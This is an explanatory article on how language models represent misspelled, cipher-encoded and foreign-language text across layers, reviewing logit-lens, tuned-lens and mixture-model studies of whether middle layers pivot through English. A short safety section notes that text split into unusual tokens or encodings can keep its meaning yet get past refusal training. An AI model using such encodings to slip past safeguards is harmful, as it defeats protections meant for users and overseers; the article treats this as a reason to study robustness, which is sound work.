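# How language models turn misspelled, encoded and foreign-language text into shared meaning, layer by layer

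## How text in different forms enters a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A chatbot runs the model repeatedly, adding one item to the text each time. Many models are trained mostly on English text. The English share is 89.7 per cent for Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). Yet people who type misspelled words, Hindi in Latin letters or even simple ciphers into a chatbot often get the same answer as they would have got in plain English. Researchers want to know how deep in the network the model's representation of such text comes to resemble that of its plain equivalent, how complete the match is, and how much of the original spelling or language remains.

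People may write "weather" as "w3ath3r", replacing the e's with digits, or as "weahter", swapping two letters by accident. The Hindi word is मौसम, which many Hindi speakers type as "mausam". ROT13, a toy cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turns "weather" into "jrngure". Base64, which writes any data using 64 common characters, turns the same word into "d2VhdGhlcg==". These are all surface forms of the same, or nearly the same, meaning (मौसम can also mean "season"). The ordinary, unencoded version is called the plaintext.

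### Tokens

Most language models receive text as a sequence of integers, not letters. A tokenizer, a separate program with its own fixed vocabulary, splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or bytes, and replaces each token with an integer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen widely used tokenizers and describes most of them as compressors that give a common word one token and a rare string several. The best-known way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches its set size. If the typo "teh" appears often in a tokenizer's training text, it may well get its own token.

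Most tokenizers also cut the text into chunks before they apply any merges, and tokens usually cannot cross a chunk boundary. *TokDrift* (2025), which compares the tokenizers of 19 open models, lists separating short runs of digits from the surrounding text as a common rule. This rule splits "w3ath3r" at each 3. The splits below follow the digit rule but are illustrative, not the output of a particular tokenizer.

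| Surface form | Origin | Illustrative split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather | plain English | weather | 1 |
| w3ath3r | digits for letters | w + 3 + ath + 3 + r | 5 |
| weahter | typo | we + ah + ter | 3 |
| मौसम | Hindi | म + ौ + स + म | 4 |
| mausam | romanized Hindi | m + aus + am | 3 |
| jrngure | ROT13 | jr + ng + ure | 3 |
| d2VhdGhlcg== | Base64 | d + 2 + Vh + dG + hl + cg + == | 7 |

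Tokenizers can split the same misspelling differently. In examples from Altıntaş and colleagues, "doctor" is a single token in both Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o, but Llama-3.2 splits the typo "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro", while GPT-4o splits it into "doct" and "ro".

Tokenizers tend to split text in non-Latin scripts into the most fragments. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for parallel texts in 111 languages, using the tokenizer of Qwen3, a recent open model. Hindi needed over four times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Odia, another Indian language, about ten times as many, although the texts had similar numbers of characters. Part of the reason is byte fallback, in which the tokenizer uses the bytes that encode a character when its vocabulary has no token for that character. A Devanagari character takes three bytes,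 while a plain Latin letter takes one. The Hindi word मौसम ("weather") therefore takes twelve bytes for its four characters, while the English word takes seven.

Changing how a question is written can make a model answer it wrongly. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting weights and sources of text but different tokenizers. They chose easy multiple-choice questions that most of the models got right, and native speakers then altered the wording. With typos and similar noise, the models lost on average 15 per cent of their accuracy in English and 21 per cent in the other languages. They lost 60 per cent when Chinese was written in Latin letters (pinyin), which would take an average score of 0.92 down to about 0.37, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers. The tokenizer isn't the only cause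 of that drop, since the annotators left out the tone marks, which distinguish many Chinese words, and pinyin is rare in training data. Models can also fail when the altered word isn't split into pieces. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the days in a week made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, even though both words are whole tokens.

These models are small, but in the one controlled comparison, increasing the size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters only reduced the average loss from 26 to 22 per cent.

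### Layers and the residual stream

Each token's integer selects one row of an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per vocabulary item. Each vector has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. "Weather" has its own row, and so do "jr", "ng" and "ure". The model doesn't receive the letters inside a token, so whatever its vectors encode about spelling comes from training.

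The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest. Wendler and colleagues give a formula for what a layer does, which in simpler notation is

$$x_{t,\ell} = x_{t,\ell-1} + F_\ell(\text{states at positions } 1 \text{ to } t \text{ after layer } \ell-1)$$

where $x_{t,\ell}$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for the token at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ computes. The layer adds its result to what was already there. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, sets out, each layer makes two such additions. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward step works on each position by itself. Because models differ in their number of layers, researchers often compare them by relative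 depth, the layer number divided by the total, so that layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both sit at 0.5.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term "residual stream" for the running total of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. They studied toy models of at most two layers, but large models have the same additive structure. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The architecture therefore doesn't require a model to discard the fact that a word was written in Devanagari, or with a typo, as it builds up the meaning. The hidden states for मौसम and "weather" could share a large component and still differ in another that records the script.

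The formula also limits where the model can combine the pieces of a fragmented word. $F_\ell$ takes only the states up to position $t$, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. At "we" and "ah" the model has no access to "ter", so it can combine all the pieces only at the last one or later.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also apply the output matrix to the hidden state from an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest there. This technique is called the logit lens.

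### Three meanings of "convergence"

Papers often report that different surface forms "converge" inside a model, and the word covers at least three separate claims.

Saying that two texts share a meaning inside a language model can mean three things. It can mean that applying the output matrix to their middle-layer states gives the same top word, as when a Hindi prompt and its English counterpart both give "weather". It can mean that the two hidden states point in nearly the same direction, which researchers usually measure with cosine similarity. Or it can mean that later layers use the two states in the same way, so that a researcher could swap one for the other, or push both in the same direction, and get the same change in the output.

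*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests versions of all three claims and shows that one can hold without another. In BLOOM, a multilingual model without a dominant training language, translated sentences had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did. Yet the tokens that its middle layers favoured were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, so readouts alone would not have revealed the similarity.

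Two hidden states can give the same top word and still be far apart. Wendler and colleagues point out that any part of a hidden state at right angles to the token vectors has no effect on the output matrix's scores, though later layers may still use it. Unrelated texts can also have similar hidden states, because hidden states often all point in roughly the same direction (anisotropy). Wu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average similarity of sentence pairs that don't match.

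Close hidden states don't necessarily play the same causal role either, since a later layer may respond to exactly the small difference between them. Evidence about causes requires an intervention. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model was continuing Spanish and Chinese text. This often shifted the sentiment of the continuation about as well as the difference between the Spanish or Chinese pair of words did. The result is good evidence for a common sentiment direction, but much weaker evidence that whole hidden states are interchangeable across languages.

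### Understanding the input and preparing the output

A language model uses the same stack of layers to interpret its input and to prepare what it will write next, but many experiments measure only the preparation.

In their best-known experiment, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" (flower), the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. They applied the logit lens at that final quotation mark. In the middle layers, the English "flower" was more likely than the Chinese 花, which overtook it only near the end. This result concerns the word the model was about to write. They didn't measure the hidden states at "fleur" itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the French word passed through anything English as the model read it.

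An input-side test uses the hidden state at the position of the word being studied, or of its last piece. Mehta and colleagues take the hidden state at one piece of a split word, insert it at a placeholder in a second prompt that gets the model to repeat whatever is there, and check whether the model writes out the longer string. If it does, the hidden state already contained information about more than that one piece.

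Some measurements don't separate how a model processes its input from how it prepares its output. Wu and colleagues represent a sentence by the hidden state at its last position, where the model has taken in the whole sentence and is preparing to continue it. High similarity between these states could come from either process. Results from the last few layers need particular caution. An answer in Hindi requires Hindi tokens, so the final states have to become specific to Hindi whatever happened earlier, and a late divergence between languages is weak evidence of how the model understood the question.

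### Rival accounts

On one account, the model translates its input into a pivot language, usually English, processes it in that language, and translates the result back. On this view, मौसम in effect becomes the English word "weather" in the early or middle layers and takes on the English word's connotations. The idea is appealing for models trained almost entirely on English, and people already do this explicitly when they translate a prompt into English before giving it to a model.

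Wendler and colleagues tested for an English pivot and came to favour a looser account, a shared concept space that leans towards English. Under this account, मौसम and "weather" lead to much the same internal concept, and English tokens lie nearest to it because English dominated the training. The logit lens can't easily distinguish the two accounts, since both would produce English words in the readouts of an English-dominated model. A lexical pivot would be close to the representation of an English word, while a concept state can also carry context, the target language and other information that no single token expresses. The finding on BLOOM suggests that translations can have similar states without any readable pivot, though BLOOM is an older model with an unusually even mix of languages, and Llama-2 may work differently.

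The early repair account holds that a model's first layers put the fragments of a word back together, so that later layers can proceed much as if the word had arrived whole. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The string "Lay" could be recovered at "ay" in the first layer, and the whole name at "la" in the fifth. They found the same progressive merging in several languages, including English and Gujarati. Early repair is compatible with a pivot or a shared concept space because it describes an earlier step. It fits fragmented words best. Joining the pieces of a typo, such as "we", "ah" and "ter", gives "weahter", which the model still has to correct. Joining the pieces of the same word in ROT13 gives "jrngure", which the model still has to decode.

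The last possibility is that the model keeps different kinds of text separate throughout. Wu and colleagues describe this as dividing the hidden-state space into disjoint subspaces, one for each type of data. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the extreme version, in which a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run in parallel. The company's researchers looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same core features (internal patterns the researchers could link to concepts such as smallness) became active across languages, and the proportion of shared features was more than twice that of a smaller model. This is evidence against full separation, at least for English, French and Chinese in that model. But the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and three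 languages with plenty of training text are a poor guide to Base64. A single model could well share concepts between French and English, repair typos early and handle ciphers by a separate route.

### Why this bears on safety

Developers can use only a limited set of examples to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Models learn to make sense of odd text from far broader training, so this ability may extend to forms that the refusal training never covered. Work by Geh and others (2025), cited by Altıntaş and colleagues, suggests such a gap, since text cut into unusual tokens kept its meaning but got past safety training. Which of the accounts is right therefore matters in practice. If a model restores the plain meaning early and its refusals depend on that meaning, then training on plaintext should carry over to misspellings, and perhaps to other languages. If it handles some forms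 separately throughout, developers may have to teach it to refuse in each of them.

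## Evidence from reading hidden states as words

The idea that language models process foreign text in English rests largely on the logit lens, a method that reads a model's intermediate hidden states as words by applying the model's output matrix to them. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, while studying OpenAI's GPT-2. Researchers have since applied it to models trained on very different mixes of languages, and the language that appears in the middle layers varies considerably between models.

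### How the readout works

To use the logit lens at layer $\ell$, a researcher takes the hidden state $x_{t,\ell}$ and puts it through the same three operations that the model performs after its last layer. The first is normalization, which in Llama models divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that long and short hidden states end up on the same scale. The other two are the multiplication by the output matrix $U$, which gives each token $v$ a score $s_v$, and the softmax, which gives it a probability $p_\ell(v)$:

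$$s = U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_{t,\ell}), \qquad p_\ell(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_w e^{s_w}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, and a middle-layer state gave a score of 3 to "flower", 1 to the Chinese 花 and 0 to the German "Blume". The probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

At the last layer, this calculation is the model's prediction. At earlier layers, it shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Training doesn't reward a model for making layer 20 readable, so a junk readout, like BLOOM's, doesn't mean the state holds no information. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, but Wendler and colleagues avoided it because its training pulls every readout towards the final, non-English answer and could erase the English they were looking for.

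### The English middle layers of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with an obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. Much ordinary text doesn't qualify, because a token such as "an" occurs in English, French and German. They used three tasks. The translation prompts, like the one that asks for "fleur" in Chinese, give four solved examples and leave the fifth for the model. The repetition prompts have the same layout, but the model only has to copy a word. The cloze prompts describe something, such as an object people use in soccer and basketball, and leave a gap for its name. The researchers began with 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, then translated them into German, French and Russian.

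Many of the German, French and Russian words take several tokens, so no single entry in the readout gives their probability. The researchers instead added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word. For "flower" these are "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a space in front. For 花 they are the character's own token and the token for its first byte. They excluded any word that starts with the same token as its English translation, as the French "photographier" does. The sum is an upper limit on the word's probability, because "f" also begins "fruit", and the first byte of 花 begins thousands of other characters.

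They found three phases. The figures below are for the largest Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, when it translates into Chinese.

| Layers | Relative depth | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Likelier version of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 0.50 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 0.51–0.88 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | 0.89–1.00 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

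Entropy measures how widely the readout spreads its probability. Equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits, so the first half of the network yields almost no prediction. One or two bits corresponds to two to four equally likely tokens. Token energy measures how well a hidden state lines up with the token vectors in the output matrix, on a scale where a typical token vector scores 100 per cent. The two smaller models, with 32 and 40 layers, went through the same phases. In all three models, the probability of the Chinese word rose sharply only in about the last five layers.

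The low token energy is the main reason Wendler and colleagues didn't conclude that Llama-2 translates everything into English. Most of the state at layer 50 points in directions that have no bearing on the next token. If the state were little more than the output vector for "flower", it would line up with the token vectors about as well as they do with one another. They took this as support for a shared concept space that leans towards English, in which English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". This is a good argument against the state being only an English word, but a weaker one against it containing an English word along with a lot of other information, because the logit lens can't be used to identify the rest of the state.

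Copying a word requires no translation, yet in the repetition task the English word still came first in the middle layers for German, French and Russian, although less clearly than in the other tasks. For Chinese, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or even faster. The researchers suspected that the tokenizer caused this difference, since all of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. But the Estonian results in their appendix are evidence against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet in the 7-billion-parameter model Estonian behaved much like Chinese on this task, with the Estonian word overtaking the English one in the middle layers.

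These results come from Llama-2, a 2023 model that few people still use. The researchers saw the same pattern for Chinese in one model from outside the Llama-2 family, Mistral-7B, but it is also an English-dominated model from 2023. Later studies have mostly kept the idea of three phases but found that whether the middle phase is in English depends on the model.

### Models with a second main language

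*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to three models trained on different text, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Only 0.1 per cent of Llama-2's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, nine tenths of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. The paper used the same three tasks, with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese.

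They also changed how they measured a word's probability. At a given layer, they read the probability of the word's first token, added that token to the prompt, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on, then multiplied these probabilities. This avoids counting "fruit" as evidence for "flower" when both words start with the same token. It also puts long words at a disadvantage, since three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give the word a probability of only 0.125.

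When the answer was a Japanese word, Llama-2's middle layers favoured its English translation, while Swallow's also gave the Japanese word a noticeable probability. In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared from the middle layers when the model copied Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. French and Chinese were not main languages for any of the three models. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured English when the answer was French and Japanese when it was Chinese. Swallow's showed both English and Japanese, with English more probable. The language that the middle layers favour can therefore vary within one model, and a language seems to have an advantage if it is related to the answer's language and has plenty of training text.

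Comparing Llama-2 with Swallow is the closest thing here to a controlled experiment, because Swallow is Llama-2 with further training. That training used only 5 per cent as many tokens as Llama-2's original two trillion, and the readouts still changed. But Swallow also has a larger vocabulary (43,176 tokens, up from 32,000). Llama-2 often has to spell a Japanese character out in bytes, which lowers the character's probability under the multiplication rule, so some of the change may come from Japanese words being easier to read off in Swallow.

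Zhong and colleagues also asked the models, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year starts in (April). Llama-2's middle layers favoured "September" or "nine", the usual start of the American school year, and April appeared only in the later layers. In Swallow, the wrong answer appeared once, at layer 36, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear. If this holds more widely, it matters more than the language of the readouts. A state that merely lies near English words would still represent April, but the content here seems to have been American in some layers. This is only one question, though, and Llama-2 eventually got it right.

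The researchers also studied the last phase, in which the answer takes on its final language, using 30 pairs of English and Japanese words that are single tokens in Swallow. They averaged the difference between the hidden states at layers 26 and 40. When they added this average to a state at layer 26, the top words in the readout changed from English to Japanese. The large changes were in a few of the vector's 5,120 entries, which the researchers took to encode language rather than meaning. This is suggestive at most, because the average would also include anything else that always changes between those layers, such as general preparation for output.

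### Which words pass through English

The experiments so far all ask for a single word, often a noun. Ordinary writing also contains articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which behave differently. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models continue short, open-ended prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, producing 720 sentences per model. For every word a model wrote, they listed the English words that had appeared in its intermediate readouts. GPT-4o then picked the closest one and scored it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). They counted a word as passing through English if its score was 4 or 5, and checked 100 scores by hand.

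When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the readouts before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". Across the whole set, nouns and verbs often had an English match. Prepositions and determiners rarely did in Llama and in Aya-23-35B, a model trained for 23 languages. In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared in the readout several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" (to grow), so some of these English words may correspond to words later in the sentence.

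I would be careful about how much of the contrast is real.

The French "du" corresponds to two English words, "of the", so a judge looking for one close English word is less likely to find a match. The scoring was generous for other words. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o rate "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". And a word counts as passing through English if any English match appears, even if the French or Dutch word was more probable in the same layers.

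The four models differed widely. The figures for Mandarin are the cleanest, because Mandarin shares no spellings with English. (Dutch does: "water" is the same word in both, so a readout of "water" proves nothing.)

| Model | Main training languages | Average tokens per Mandarin word | Mandarin words with an English match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 3.52 | 69% |
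| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 1.47 | 41% |

English appeared less in models whose developers concentrated on more languages. The table is also evidence against the tokenizer being the main cause. Gemma and Aya split Mandarin words into similarly few pieces, but their rates differ by 30 points. Mixtral splits them into more than twice as many pieces as Gemma does, yet the two models have nearly the same rate.

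Schut and colleagues conclude that these models select meaningful words in a space centred on English, a stronger claim than Wendler and colleagues' proposal of a shared concept space. The readouts alone can't settle which claim is right. Support for the stronger one comes partly from steering experiments, in which vectors derived from English sentences worked best even when the output was in another language.

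### A deliberately multilingual model

Most of these measurements compare English with one other language, so they would miss a third language in the middle layers. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, tracked 13 languages at once. They gave 54 translation tasks to Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model trained further on Chinese. At each layer, they added up the probabilities of the answer and its synonyms for each language.

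When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages had noticeable probabilities between layers 20 and 27 of 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama showed mainly English until the final layers, and Chinese-LLaMA showed mainly Chinese through most of the network. But English was still the most probable language in Aya's middle layers, so Aya's balanced training weakened the lean towards English without removing it.

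The English-to-Chinese example is an imperfect test of a pivot because the English word is already in the prompt and could have carried over. The Japanese readouts have a similar problem because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, and the researchers acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in their word lists. Their statistics, which cover all 54 tasks, are more persuasive. They report that Aya's readouts differed significantly from Llama's for eight of the 13 languages, although they name only seven.

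They also found that the language of the answer affected the readouts more than the language of the question did. Using a language for the answer made a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages, but using it for the question did so for only seven. We would expect this if the readout at the end of a prompt mostly reflects how the model prepares the next word.

In a separate experiment, Trinley and colleagues looked for units in Aya's feed-forward steps that responded differently to sentences mixing two languages. The units most active on mixed sentences were mainly in layers 27 to 31, with a spike in layer 31. They concede that because the test separates mixed from unmixed text, it probably found units that respond to mixing itself, rather than the units for particular languages they had expected to find.

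### When the middle layers stay in the language of the question

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) found that less English in a model's middle layers was associated with worse performance in other languages, which suggests that the English is more than a bias. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). The questions came from Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages; mMMLU, a knowledge test in 15; and mHellaSwag, a common-sense test in 10. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answer options in the question's language with that of the same options in English.

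In the smaller models (Gemma 2B and 9B, and Qwen 3B), the early and last layers favoured the language of the question, while the middle layers favoured English. In Gemma 27B, the language of the question was ahead from layer 22 onwards, roughly the second half of the network. Qwen 7B and 32B showed a similar trend from layers 4 and 40 respectively. The researchers infer that larger models process each language in a separate region instead of a shared one. They support this with a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states for 50 parallel questions. The languages overlapped for much of Gemma 9B's depth, but less fully and over fewer layers in Gemma 27B.

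Copying from the prompt is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The prompts list the answer options in the language of the question but not in English, so a model can raise the probability of the Hindi options just by copying them. Larger models may do this better or earlier.

The link with performance comes from correlations across languages. Lim and colleagues define positive transfer from one language to another as the share of questions the model answers correctly in the first language that it also answers correctly in the second. If a model gets 80 questions right in English and 60 of those right in Swahili, the transfer from English to Swahili is 0.75. Languages whose own words dominated the middle layers tended to receive less transfer. The correlation was very strong on mHellaSwag, between −0.9 and −1.0 in all three Qwen models, but it rests on only ten languages.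 On Belebele, which covers far more languages, it was −0.5 in Qwen 3B, −0.1 in 7B and zero in 32B.

The association fades in the large model, where language-specific processing is supposed to be most common. The researchers suggest that large models have enough capacity to store knowledge separately for each language. Their measure of transfer also depends on overall accuracy, since a model that answers few questions correctly in Swahili can have few that it answers correctly in both Swahili and English. A language with little training text could therefore score poorly just because the model is less accurate in it. The researchers got better evidence by pushing hidden states towards English, which raised accuracy in the smaller models but had less effect in the larger ones.

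### What training mix and word type explain

The mix of training languages is the best-supported explanation for which languages appear in the middle layers. Swallow and Chinese-LLaMA both began as Llama-2, and in both, further training brought the new language into those layers. Comparisons between unrelated models also support this explanation, though those models differ in size, architecture and tokenizer too. But the training mix isn't yet enough to predict which language will appear in a given case. How closely the languages are related predicts the results for LLM-jp but not for Swallow, where Japanese was more probable when the model translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese. Zhong and colleagues raise the possibility that Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, but say this would be hard to verify.

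Word type explains some of the variation within a single model. Because the single-word experiments use lists of nouns, they probably make the middle layers look more English than they are when a model writes whole sentences. It is less clear why articles and prepositions differ. They may depend so much on the grammar of the sentence that there is no language-neutral concept to pass through, or the scoring may miss their English counterparts.

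Model size is the most confusing factor. Wendler and colleagues saw the same English phase in Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whereas Lim and colleagues found that it faded in larger Gemma and Qwen models. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but in their results the 35-billion-parameter Aya shows less English than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. There is no common size threshold either, since Qwen 7B behaves like a large model and Gemma 9B like a small one.

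Gemma-2-27B showed the most English of the four models that Schut and colleagues tested, yet it is also one of the clearest cases of language-specific processing in the study by Lim and colleagues. Both results can be true because the first study measured whether an English match appears at all, and the second measured which language is more probable. The tasks also differ, since the model writes freely in one and sees the answer options in advance in the other. Running both measures on the same prompts, without the answer options, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model and how much from the method.

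## How far vocabulary readouts exaggerate English

At least some of the English that appears in the middle layers comes from the logit lens and not from the model. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several readouts to the same hidden states and found that the logit lens gave English substantially more probability than a method that doesn't use the output matrix did. In some models, though, English shows up under both methods.

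### Why the output matrix can mislead

Training doesn't require the middle layers to be readable, so a model could store the concept of weather along one direction at layer 15 and only later move it to the direction the output matrix matches with the word "weather". Until then, the logit lens compares the state with the wrong directions. This drift can make a readout meaningless or, worse, plausible but wrong.

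Even when the readout works, the softmax can turn a slight lean towards English into a large one. Suppose a state has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the output vector for "flower" and 0.16 with the vector for 花, and these become scores of 10 and 8. Ignoring all other tokens, "flower" gets 88 per cent of the probability and 花 gets 12 per cent, even though the state is almost as close to 花 as to "flower" and most of it lines up with neither.

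The vocabulary can also favour English, because English words more often appear whole in a readout. Wendler and colleagues addressed this by adding up the probabilities of a word's possible first tokens, but this method works only when the researcher knows in advance which word to look for.

A state near an English token therefore needn't be an English word, as the idea of a shared concept space already allows.

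### The tuned lens

To correct for drift, the tuned lens changes the readout to

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell\, x_{t,\ell} + b_\ell)\big)$$

where the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ are chosen to bring the adjusted state as close as possible to the state after the last layer. Bayazit and colleagues fitted theirs to web text in 27 languages, with equal numbers of examples from each, so that English wouldn't dominate the fit.

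The tuned lens can predict the final state without showing what the current layer contains. Suppose the state at layer 10 records that a text is in Turkish but doesn't yet contain the next word. The next token will almost certainly be Turkish, so the lens can reduce its error by raising the scores of common Turkish tokens. Turkish tokens will then rank highly in the readout, whether or not the model goes on to use a concept that lies closer to English.

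In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The logit lens showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and finally the Chinese answer. The tuned lens showed the answer from early layers onward, with "big" still in its list at some layers but ranked lower. They found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

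These results support Wendler and colleagues' decision to avoid the tuned lens. If it shows little English, that is weak evidence against a pivot.

### Comparing readouts on the same states

Bayazit and colleagues tested up to 27 languages and up to 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, a recent multilingual model. They first repeated the single-word copying, gap-filling and translation tasks in three models. When translating between two non-English languages, Llama-2-7B still often gave the English word a fairly high probability. Aya-23-8B did this less, and Apertus-8B did it least.

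They then tested ordinary text, where there is no list of correct words to look up. One set of prompts consisted of 882 questions in ten non-English languages from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. At each layer, the researchers used the readout to generate a short continuation from the middle of the question, and a separate program, GlotLID, identified its language. This measure is rougher than looking up a known word, because some models' continuations were hard to interpret and a language identifier may do poorly on garbled text.

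For comparison, they used a Gaussian mixture, which involves no words at all. They ran sentences in each language through the model, collected the hidden states at each layer, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states. They could then ask which language's distribution a new state fits best. If $g_k(x)$ is the density of language $k$ at state $x$, the probability of language $j$ is

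$$q(j) = \frac{g_j(x)}{\sum_k g_k(x)}$$

If a state from a Turkish question had a density of 6 under Turkish, 3 under English and 1 under French, it would count as 60 per cent Turkish, 30 per cent English and 10 per cent French.

On the INCLUDE questions, the raw logit lens gave English a large share of the probability. The tuned lens and the mixture both moved much of that share to the language of the question. The mixture differed most clearly from the raw logit lens between half and three quarters of the way through the network, in models with moderate multilingual ability. In Llama-3.1, for example, the logit lens still strongly favoured English at layers where the mixture already favoured the language of the question.

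The mixture also differed from the logit-lens readouts on when languages mix. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its language estimates became much less certain near the start of the network, and certainty recovered through the middle and late layers. The logit-lens readouts generally changed much later. In the table below, accuracy is each model's score on a broader version of INCLUDE covering 44 language groups, on which GPT-2 scored 26 per cent.

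| Model | Accuracy | Certainty of the mixture through the layers | When the mixture favours another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | drops early, then recovers | sometimes English, sometimes others |
| OLMo-2-7B | 34% | high almost throughout | rarely with confidence |
| Aya-23-8B | 40% | drops early, then recovers | English for a limited stretch of layers |
| Apertus-8B | 53% | low until a late rise | almost always a language other than English |

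OLMo-2 is an exception: although it is English-centred, its states for different languages stay in separate regions through almost all of its layers. Its readouts still lean towards English. Apparently, a model can keep languages apart even when its states lie closest to English words under the output matrix.

Whether the questions were about science, the humanities or social science made little difference. Adding more candidate languages lowered the mixture's certainty, as we would expect when the probability is split among more options.

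The mixture and the logit lens measure different things, so the mixture's result does not show that the logit lens is wrong. The mixture compares a state with those the model produces while reading each language, whereas the logit lens relates the state to the words the model might write next. A state could resemble other Turkish states because it still records Turkish spelling, while also containing a concept closest to an English word. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture may pick up script or tokenization as well as language. Its results are stable across subjects, which reduces the concern that it picks up topic but does not address whether it picks up script.

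The mixture also has no category for a language-neutral state, so it has to assign such a state to one language or divide it among several. This may explain the results for Apertus, where a language that is neither English nor the language of the question can rank highest. A model has no obvious reason to use Finnish as an intermediate step in answering a Turkish question, for example.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth, because nobody can observe which language a hidden state is "in". They can document that the readouts disagree but "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation". They didn't test whether changing the states would support one readout over the other.

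### The disagreement during training

Bayazit and colleagues compared the mixture and the logit lens in ten saved versions each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion. The two readouts seldom gave the same top language at any stage, so their disagreement isn't limited to poorly trained models. They agreed least in Apertus, the better multilingual model.

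In OLMo-2, the two readouts also changed at different times. The mixture separated the languages clearly from the first saved version, while the logit lens took the first 20 to 30 per cent of training to settle on one language. Confident pivots, where a language other than the text's own got a probability of at least 0.6, were rare under the mixture, but under the logit lens they were moderately common and slowly increased. In Apertus, both readouts changed abruptly between about 20 and 40 per cent of the way through training. Most of the changes in both models were in the late layers.

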